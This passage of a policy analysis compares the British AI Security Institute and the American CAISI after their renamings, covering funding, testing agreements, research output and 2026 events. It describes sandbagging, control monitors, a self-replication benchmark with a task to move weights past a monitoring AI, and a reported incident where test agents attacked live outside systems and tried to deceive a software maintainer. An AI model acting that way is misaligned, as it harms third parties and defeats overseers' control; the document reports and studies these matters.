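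The institute faced a more serious test in the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and disbanded DSIT, of which it was a directorate. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that a new department would need a year to settle in, "an eternity in AI", and asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

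That move was part of a reorganisation meant to bring AI and science closer to the centre of government, mostly for economic growth. Anderson, who was defending the reorganisation, gave no separate security reason for the institute's new home, and a government that had just abolished the parent department could easily have left the institute with the business ministry. The move is therefore weak evidence that the security framing was at work, even though national security is one of the few subjects that prime ministers deal with personally.

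A better case for security framing in Britain comes from October 2026, when the government promised the institute another £120 million. It said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that public services and businesses had to be resilient to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The money was part of a group of AI security projects worth at least £415 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). An institute with "Security" in its name obviously fits in such a group.

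But by then OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and two days before the announcement governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Ministers would have wanted to pay for testing whatever the institute was called. techUK, which represents technology companies, had also asked for more money for the institute before the Budget and called the result "a welcome win". Its reasons were the institute's technical expertise and influence abroad. Some of the incidents that prompted the spending would also have fitted the old name, since they involved models doing things their developers hadn't intended.

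The British institute therefore didn't need its 2025 renaming to survive. The new name may have won goodwill in Washington, as several commentators suspected, and perhaps made it easier to claim the money that became available after the incidents.

### Budgets, staff and legal standing

The official figures show how different the two bodies are in size. A dash means that the official sources used here give no number.

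| Year | Body | Budget | Staff | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK institute | £66m (2025/26) | More than 100 technical staff | Directorate of DSIT, no statute |
| 2025 | US centre | – | – | Part of NIST, no statute |
| 2026 | UK institute | £60m planned (2026/27), before the extra £120m | – | Part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, no statute |
| 2026 | US centre | Up to $10m (fiscal 2026) | – | Part of NIST, no statute |
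| From 2027 | UK institute | £60m a year planned to 2029/30, before the extra £120m | – | No statute, though ministers proposed one in 2024 |
| From 2027 | US centre | $20m or $100m a year in rival House proposals | – | Statutory, if Congress passes a bill |

The British staff figure comes from the AI Security Institute's description of itself and leaves out its policy and operations teams. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment, so the gap between the two bodies is larger than its annual budget suggests. If the government spread the extra £120 million evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year.

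The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. That is right for the £60 million planned for 2026/27, or roughly $80 million at the exchange rate used by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The $10 million is closer to a ninth of the previous year's £66 million.

The $10 million is also a ceiling. In the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. Congress had set the same ceiling in fiscal 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute.

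Congress was mainly responsible for the American funding. A single bill funds the departments of Commerce and Justice and the science agencies. The House committee's version, written under a Republican majority, came to $12.8 billion (19%) more than Trump had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Trump signed the final act on 23 January 2026. Sharing a budget with weather satellites and the census made an institute safer than it would have been if it had depended on the White House's enthusiasm.

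No law has yet given the centre a permanent basis. The nearest attempt came in June 2026, when the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's separate bill to do so. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The change would put "security", the word that supposedly saved the American centre in 2025, into its name for the first time.

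The same bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Nobody on the committee opposed the centre, but no member insisted on funding it properly. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say what the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman supported more money but didn't want a dispute over the amount to hold up the bill.

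The broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for three years. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before 3 January, when the Democrats take over the House. A week later, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had drafted with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Their disagreement doesn't directly concern the centre, but it makes a quick vote less likely.

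British ministers proposed a statute for the institute but haven't put one through Parliament. In November 2024 Kyle said that planned AI legislation would make the institute an arm's-length public body with a basis in law. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October, Baroness Lloyd answered a similar question about binding powers by describing the institute's scientific research. Both institutes therefore still depend on ministers' goodwill. In Britain that goodwill has been enough to secure a budget several times larger.

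### The testing agreements

A testing institute also needs models to test. The American institute signed its two publicly announced agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 under its old name. It also had an agreement with xAI that neither side had announced. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, revealed it in a podcast on 4 March 2025, and Axios' sources said Biden's officials had negotiated and signed it. So at least three frontier developers had agreed to cooperate before security framing became official policy.

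The institute still received new models during the worst of the uncertainty. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said both governments' institutes had tested the model before release.

On 5 May 2026 the renamed centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It was at least xAI's second agreement. CAISI said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Five large American developers had now agreed to give the government early access, though Meta was not among them.

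The announcement describes fairly deep access. The centre can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because an ordinary model will refuse to help make a nerve agent whether or not it is capable of helping. Testers can use the versions with weaker safeguards or none to measure what the model can do, which is roughly what a criminal would get by stealing it or getting round its safeguards.

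The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Officials from other departments may take part, and they send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. A weapons expert can therefore compare a model's answers with secret information without showing that information to the developer. The founders originally argued for government testing on this basis in 2023, and the agreements put the idea into practice.

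By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by its own count, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Counting from the first published evaluation in late 2024, that would average a little over two a month, an impressive rate for such a small office. Outsiders can't check the total, and an evaluation might be anything from a week of standard questions to months of attempted break-ins. The total shows that companies kept supplying models, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly the centre tested them.

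Security framing probably helped to get this access for the classified work, because a developer's lawyers will find it easier to hand a stripped model to officials who deal with weapons every day than to an office that might also publish a report on the model's political bias. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's agreements also came after the change. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core work, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as largely unchanged. The companies were mostly agreeing to the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted two years before.

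The timing suggests another motive. The day before the announcement, reports appeared that the administration was considering compulsory reviews of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. A company that expects compulsory testing has good reason to join a voluntary scheme and help shape it. The reports can't be the whole explanation, because the five companies must have started negotiating before they appeared, but the companies had probably noticed that the discussion was moving toward compulsory testing.

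Microsoft's reasons for its agreement covered security, safety and commerce. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, mentioned national security, "large-scale public safety risks", and the need to build trust in AI systems. She also said that good tests show whether a system is "working as intended". Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords, in the debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had early access because developers respected it. Ministers tend to praise their own staff, but the explanation is sensible, since a company benefits more from a tester's skill than from its name.

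Security language didn't protect Anthropic itself. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department still relied on the company for national security testing under a renegotiated agreement, even as Trump and his defence secretary planned to phase out Anthropic's products across the government.

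### Climate research and foreign aid

Advocates of climate research and foreign aid had used security arguments for much longer than anyone in AI. Their experience under Trump is a useful comparison, although two cases can't show how often such arguments succeed.

In 2007 a board of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought and flooding would worsen existing conflicts. This argument remained effective in Trump's first term. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018, Congress called climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States" and ordered the Pentagon to report on the danger to its bases. Trump signed the act, and the Pentagon delivered the report in January 2019.

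The same argument failed in his second term. On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was ending 91 social science studies, including work on the effects of climate change, to save $30 million in the first year. Two days later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap" and that it did training and warfighting. The president had signed the 2018 act himself, and the retired officers' reasoning had not changed. But the new defence secretary defined security more narrowly, and the label protected only work that fit his definition. The studies' low cost, about $330,000 each for the year, did not save them either.

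Civilian climate science had a different defence. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service and much of the government's climate research, by about a quarter. Congress instead gave it $6.2 billion. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, the Republican majority justified this with better forecasts, early warnings that "protect lives and property", fisheries science and new weather satellites. This is a safety argument in the old, broad sense, not one about enemies. The total doesn't show how much of the agency's climate research survived, and senators who protect forecasting may not protect research on long-term warming.

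Foreign aid did much worse, even though its supporters had long presented it as a cheap way to prevent wars. James Mattis, then commander of American forces in the Middle East, told senators in 2013 that if they didn't fully fund the State Department he would have to buy more ammunition. On his first day back in office, Trump signed *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid*, which ordered a 90-day pause in development aid. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then said that every programme had to make America safer, stronger or more prosperous.

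Aid workers had claimed for decades to do that, but Rubio now decided whether they did. On 10 March 2025 he announced he was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), about 5,200 contracts. The agency stopped delivering aid on 1 July, and the State Department took over what was left. The first exemptions from the freeze included emergency food and military financing for Israel and Egypt. Security arguments therefore protected aid for weapons, but did little for clinics and schools whose supporters said they prevented wars.

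The AI centre was safer than either programme for reasons that had little to do with its label. Trump's officials already believed that AI-assisted hacking and Chinese competition were real, while many of them doubted that climate change was a threat or that foreign aid benefited America. USAID spent billions of dollars a year, mostly on people who couldn't vote in American elections. The AI centre cost at most $10 million, and several of the richest companies in the country wanted to keep working with it.

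## What the institutes worked on after the renaming

Critics of the renaming claimed that security framing narrows the institutes' work. If so, both should have published relatively less about misalignment and domestic harms after 2025, and more about weapons, hacking and foreign rivals. But the share of the British institute's posts about misalignment grew from almost nothing to a quarter. The American centre fits the prediction better, since a third of its later publications are about Chinese models and none is mainly about misalignment or domestic harms.

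### Counting the publications

The AI Security Institute listed 97 posts on its blog from February 2024 to late October 2026, 25 of them from before it changed its name on 14 February 2025. NIST listed 21 items for the American centre, about 15 of them from after the June 2025 change. The sorting below is the author's own. Each item goes into one group, according to the main danger in its title and summary:

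- **Misuse** includes attacks on models and the safeguards against them.
- **Misalignment and loss of control** includes ways to monitor or contain a disobedient model, and agents that exceed their instructions.
- **Domestic harms** is stretched to cover persuasion, flattery by chatbots, and AI failures in public systems where there is no attacker.
- **Foreign systems** means evaluations of particular Chinese models.
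- **General** is everything else, mostly testing methods, software tools, partnerships and reports on several dangers at once.

| Group | UK before (25) | UK after (72) | US before (6) | US after (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic harms | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| General | 19 | 28 | 5 | 9 |

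In Britain, the share of posts about misalignment rose from 4% to 25%, and the share about misuse rose from 12% to 26%. Domestic harms stayed at 8%. The share of general posts fell as the first two rose, partly because a new institute writes more progress reports and recruitment notices than an established one.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Three British posts, on agents that cheat in tests or probe the boundaries of a test environment, could go under general methods instead of misalignment, which would reduce misalignment's share to about a fifth. A British comparison of open-weight models (those with published weights) singled out two Chinese ones, but it is listed under misuse because it was about how far such models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking.

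The British list is also missing five posts. Four are early ones that appear on a separate page of the AI Security Institute's organisational news, and the fifth is UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Adding them would barely change the percentages.

The American items have no dates, so they can be placed only by their order and the name they use for the centre. One item about AI agents could belong to either period and is counted in the earlier one. Another describes the June 2025 renaming but appears among items from November 2024, so someone probably rewrote an old page. There are too few American items for the percentages to mean much, but the five evaluations of Chinese models stand out.

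A count like this gives a year's research and a short notice the same weight. It also can't show what the institutes would have published under their old names. AI agents became much more capable during these months, which made misalignment easier to test and more urgent, so an institute still called "Safety" might have published more about it. But the British figures rule out the simplest version of the critics' claim, that a body with "Security" in its name would stop studying dangers that don't involve an attacker.

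### What the unpublished work hides

Secrecy probably makes the British institute look less focused on weapons than it is. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, says the institute cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It leaves out the details of "dual-use science", the programme that covers chemistry and biology. Only two posts on the institute's blog are labelled "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026, although the institute had been testing models' chemical and biological abilities since at least the spring of 2024. Misuse therefore probably takes up a larger share of staff time than the table suggests, and misalignment a smaller one.

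The American centre leaves far more of its evaluations unpublished. NIST lists at most four of the more than 40 that the centre had counted by early May 2026. Two covered American models and date from before the renaming, and the other two covered DeepSeek's models.

The subjects of the missing evaluations are harder to guess. Developers supplied weakened versions of their models, which suit tests of whether a model could help a criminal. But testers can also use them to observe how a model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm, and the centre still had a head of AI safety. Some of the 40 evaluations may well have tested for misalignment. The American zero in the table therefore means only that the centre has published nothing mainly about misalignment, and its staff may still study it.

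### The British research agenda

Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described the renaming as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting AI-enabled threats and crime. The agenda that UK AISI published less than three months later doesn't fit that description. Staff wrote that they chose topics with the potential for "severe and widespread harm" or for threats to national security, so a large enough danger qualified even if it had no connection to an enemy.

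They listed six areas of risk. Three were kinds of misuse: hacking, dual-use science and ordinary crime. A fourth, autonomous systems, covered models that act harmfully without proper human oversight. The last two, societal resilience and human influence, covered how AI might harm ordinary users and the people living among them.

The institute also had separate teams for control and alignment. Control researchers assume a model may have bad aims and try to stop it from acting on them, for instance by having another model monitor it. Alignment researchers try to give the model the right aims. A day after the agenda appeared, the alignment team posted UK AISI's longer account of its plans, in which it wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond human-level ability.

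The control team gave an example of the reasoning it wanted developers to use. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent working inside it will not leak sensitive data. The company has to support three claims:

1. A red team has drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The safeguards will work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The company has made a cautious estimate, from the test results, of the chance of a leak in real use.

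The argument fails if any of these fails. Khlaaf and West, who complain that AI safety cases lack an agreed threshold, could object that the team didn't say how small the chance of a leak must be. But the team did at least try to reason about a particular system in a particular place, as Khlaaf and West want.

The agenda also dealt with sandbagging, which has little to do with terrorism. A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly in a test or hides how it would otherwise behave. It might do this by recognising the test, by waiting until the date suggests that testing is over, or by misbehaving so rarely that testers are unlikely to see it. A model that misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test runs without misbehaving (0.999^100).

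The alignment team planned to start with honesty, since an honest system could help with the rest of the research. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. A known weakness is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would take impractically long to refute it. The team hoped to find debate rules that prevent this, prove mathematically what training under those rules would produce if it ran to completion, and then test whether real training produces the same result.

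The institute added societal resilience to its work in 2025, the same year it took the name "Security", though the subject doesn't involve an attacker. Its staff planned to look at overreliance on AI, markets disrupted by many interacting agents, harm to health from unreliable answers, and failures in critical infrastructure. These are close to the accidents that the Center for AI Policy feared the institute would ignore. The results so far cover less than the plan. After setting out their approach in the summer of 2025, staff published an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use and a pilot study of how much AI helps people at work. Both are useful background, but they are more about how people use AI than about the harm its failures cause.

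### Paying for alignment research

The British government also funded misalignment research outside the institute. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million led by the institute. Researchers could get up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered computing credits. The government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, quotes Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute. He said alignment had been "at the heart of" its work since its first day and described that work as "safeguarding our national security". He was already talking about misalignment as a security matter while advocates were still trying to persuade defence agencies that it was one.

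By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications from 42 countries. One went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep an AI system behaving as intended. Another went to researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict, and hope this will let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

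Only part of the £27 million is British public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of it, about a fifth, to OpenAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, charitable funders and the Canadian and Australian governments also supported the project. It is unclear how much the 60 projects have received. In February, officials described £27 million as the total available, but the project's website later listed over £27 million as awarded. If the website is right, the average grant is around £450,000.

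The fund's future is less certain than its size suggests. In February, the government and the institute both promised to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The government was evidently willing to pay for alignment research once under the security label, but it hasn't made that funding a regular part of the budget.

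### Self-replication and persuasion

The 2023 plan for the British institute mentioned models that copy themselves as one sign of possible loss of control. The renamed institute built a test for this ability, called RepliBench, and published it in the spring of 2025. Its researchers broke the ability down into smaller ones and wrote tasks for each, 50 in total according to the agenda. In one task, a model has to do a legitimate job while moving another model's weights elsewhere without a second AI system noticing. Testers can therefore see which parts of the ability a model already has, long before it could copy itself.

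In 2025 and 2026 the institute expanded this line of work to cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do. It examined three versions of Anthropic's Claude for misalignment, one of them before release, and ran a game in which researchers tried ten ways to detect sandbagging. It later tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and published a benchmark for whether agents can break out of the sealed environments where testers keep them.

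The institute kept publishing research on persuasion, although this work fit the new remit less clearly. Kyle had said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, which people could easily have read as a reason to stop studying political influence, but nobody seems to have done so. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of people who used chatbots for political information, and in December the journal *Science* published its experiments on how AI models persuade. Staff later found that the way users phrase a question affects how much a model flatters them, and built a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

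The agenda also covered one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and whether chatbots' advice on health or relationships leaves people better or worse off. These are consumer harms, but staff linked manipulation to social instability and to the social engineering that hackers use, and described deceptive behaviour as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". The British institute found a way to study something very close to the companion chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, a subject that seemed to fall outside a strict security frame.

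### The August 2026 test report

The most important British finding about misalignment came from a test of misuse. On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving a system that was running a hacking exercise. They stopped the exercise within about an hour and found that some of the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute described the incident that August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

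The testers had been comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break into them, in 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to trick a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gave the same figures and noted that nobody had specifically told the agent to deceive anyone.

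If each run used only one model, about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 went wrong, compared with none of the other 44 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind, so one unlucky run may have led to several of the other failures.

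The institute qualified its findings. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed, but in others an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The testers also couldn't be sure when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world rather than in a fictional exercise.

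Whether this was misalignment depends a little on the definition. The agents pursued the goal the testers had set, using means the testers had not wanted. They were more like the robotic arm that only appeared to grasp an object than a model with a hidden goal of its own. But no attacker was involved, and the institute called it the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception.

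The episode supports the argument that misuse tests prepare an institute to study misalignment, since the simulated networks and the records of the agents' actions served both purposes. It also answers one worry about the security frame, that an institute would treat such a case as a containment failure and never ask why the model did it. British staff tightened internet access and added live monitoring, but they also studied the episode as an alignment problem. In September they found that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October they published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

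According to the report, a lapse in the institute's own safety practice led to an accident. Staff had decided to allow internet access when models were weaker, and admitted that they had not reconsidered that quickly enough as models improved. General monitoring caught the problem only afterwards.

### What became of bias

None of the British institute's 72 posts since the renaming is about bias, discrimination or fairness, and its agenda doesn't list any of them as a priority. None of the 25 earlier posts is about these subjects either, though *Our approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, included a case study of bias in language models.

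A set of grants may also have lost its connection with bias. In October 2024 the institute invited proposals on "systemic AI safety". This was presumably the scheme in which Meyer found that the suggested topics included biased transport and emergency services. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced the 20 chosen projects in April 2025, after the renaming, with up to £200,000 available for each. By then the institute described the aim as protecting societal systems and critical infrastructure from disruption. Some of the projects may still have dealt with unfair treatment, but the institute no longer introduced them that way.

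A few related questions survived in other forms. As part of its work on deception, the institute planned to study whether AI systems can fool some groups of people more easily than others. Like NIST's tests of facial recognition, this compares groups, but they are groups of people a model might deceive rather than people it judges. Privacy fared about as badly as bias. In a July 2025 international exercise on testing agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led the work on cybersecurity.

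Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" was not quite accurate about bias, because the institute had at least begun to study it. But critics can't point to a large published programme on bias that the renaming ended, which slightly weakens their case.

### What the American centre published

A week after Lutnick's announcement, NIST's acting director described the new centre to the agency's outside advisers. His slides, *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), presented it as industry's main contact in government, with the job of "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. They didn't mention weapons or foreign rivals. Only about half of the centre's publications since then fit this description.

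The other half of the centre's work is on Chinese models. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek's models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, two versions of Z.ai's GLM that summer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lutnick had asked for this kind of work. The number of these evaluations rose from one in 2025 to four in 2026. The centre assessed GLM-5.2 after its release in June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months later, so keeping up is a lot of work for a small office.

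The British and American bodies evaluated Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A separate British study found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These results matter beyond concerns about China. Nobody can take back a model's weights once its developer has published them, so it helps to know how soon abilities that companies now control will be available to anyone.

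The other half of the centre's output is about measurement and standards. It published guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after their release. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. With OpenMined, a nonprofit, it is developing ways to test AI systems without exposing confidential data. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to ensure that agents work securely for their users and with one another.

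None of this work is directly about misalignment, but some of it is close. Better statistics help with any test, including tests for misalignment, and an agent that works securely for its users should not be pursuing its own aims. The January 2026 request for information on agent security comes closest. It covered misaligned models, but it counts as misuse in the table because the other two dangers it covered were attacks. The centre's newest publication, on how to prepare for incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", could also count as misalignment work, depending on what causes the incidents. If both were reclassified, misalignment would account for two of the 15 American items, still well below the British share.

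### NIST's instructions to its partners

The best-known evidence that the American government removed safety and fairness from its institute's work dates from March 2025, three months before the renaming. NIST works with outside researchers and companies through a consortium, whose members sign a cooperative research agreement. Citing a report in Wired, Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

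NIST doesn't appear to have published that agreement, so the exact wording rests on press reports, which differ on an important point. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. That would be closer to a ban than dropping the terms from a list of wanted skills, which suggests only that NIST is no longer looking for them. Smith's version is more cautious, and nothing NIST has published shows that the agency went further than Smith reported.

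NIST renamed the AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium at the end of May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST told existing members that they would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The National (2026) reported that the group would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so at least one of the original dangers remained on the agenda after NIST dropped "safety" from the name.

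The 2025 instructions are poor evidence against security framing in particular. According to Smith, NIST justified the new priority by "human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and took its language about ideological bias from an order that Trump had signed in January. It did not cite national security. The body was also still called the AI Safety Institute when members received the new agreement. Fairness was being removed because the administration disliked it, regardless of the institute's name.

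### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The network dropped "safety" in favour of measurement, as the Americans had done, instead of adopting "security" as Britain had.

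The aims changed as well. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* set out to promote a common approach to AI safety and share the benefits of AI with countries at all stages of development, and it listed research on the risks of advanced AI as one of four priorities. The renamed group concentrates on how to run a good evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists practices that members agreed on, including setting clear objectives, reporting methods openly, and testing models in different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work better in some than in others.

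Members disagreed on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk. A mathematics test, for example, does not. But this is an odd question for safety institutes to leave open, and it shows how far a measurement body can move from its original purpose without anyone rejecting that purpose.

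Nobody has said publicly who asked for the name change. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed it to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that called it a "re-focus", and MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* quotes a similar explanation from the head of the Korean institute. Suspicion that Washington asked for it is reasonable but unconfirmed. Washington had dropped the word "safety" six months earlier, and its new centre already had "standards" in its name, but Britain had also dropped "safety" and gained the coordinator's job.

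The change did at least keep the Americans involved. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the members' conclusions on the centre's behalf, and the network met again in Seoul in July 2026. Not every member had to drop "safety" from its own institute's name. Canada and Australia still have AI Safety Institutes, and the British institute signed a new partnership with the Australian one in May 2026.

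### Why the two bodies diverged

Britain and the United States renamed their institutes within four months of each other, and both described the main dangers as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This shared description did not determine what the institutes worked on. Britain's, which now had "Security" in its name, published 18 posts mostly about misalignment and loss of control, while the American institute, renamed for "Standards and Innovation", published none.

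The ministers' statements accompanying the new names probably made some difference to the institutes' work. Kyle told his institute, in several speeches and letters, that loss of control over AI was still part of its remit. Lutnick asked for "demonstrable" risks and foreign comparisons, and the centre produced many such comparisons. A director in London who wanted to hire alignment researchers could quote Kyle, while one in Washington would have had to rely on general phrases.

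Funding matters at least as much. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff, enough for separate teams on control, alignment and human influence alongside the weapons experts. The American centre, on at most $10 million a year, would have struggled to cover half of these subjects even if Lutnick had named them all. British staff were also already planning research on loss of control in August 2024, while the American institute had always focused more on standards. Some of the apparent narrowing in Washington may just be a small office continuing its original work.

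With only two cases, and most of the American work not publicly visible, nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed. The comparison gives no reason to think that security framing *encourages* work on misalignment, since the British institute might have done as much or more under its old name, but it does show that a government can adopt the framing and continue that work. For bias, the outcome was the same in both countries despite the differences in money and staff. Both governments had explicitly turned against the subject. The British government said that its institute would not focus on bias, and the American government redefined bias as an ideological problem.

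## Whether the narrowed mandate widened again in 2026

People who defended the renamings argued that a surviving institute could resume its old work once politicians wanted it. In 2026 American politicians did want some of it, because officials who had mocked AI safety a year earlier grew alarmed at a model that was very good at hacking, and then at models that had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. That made the year a fair test, at least in the United States, of whether a narrowed mandate can widen again. By October the American centre had helped to write federal guidance on AI systems that disobey their operators, but intelligence and defence officials had received most of the new authority, and nobody had restored the work on bias or privacy.

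### From Mythos to an executive order

The government's alarm began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 50 companies. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, published in May, the model was so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

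The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, wrote that officials were now discussing a government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's officials proposed it. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, had complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer quoted a New York Times report that the review process might resemble one Britain was developing.

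At this point, the argument for using a security framing to preserve the American centre looked very strong. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give the centre early access to their models, and Platformer expected it to handle the reviews. If the government had abolished the centre in 2025, it would have had no such office to turn to.

Then Trump signed an order that did not mention the centre. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, a person familiar with the matter said the centre had been told to take down its announcement of the new agreements while the White House worked on the order. The Commerce Department declined to explain the omission. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was "being reduced or simply redefined".

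### How Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computers. Agencies were to protect federal systems, help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defences, and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and patch software flaws. Section 3 deals with the frontier models themselves, in four steps:

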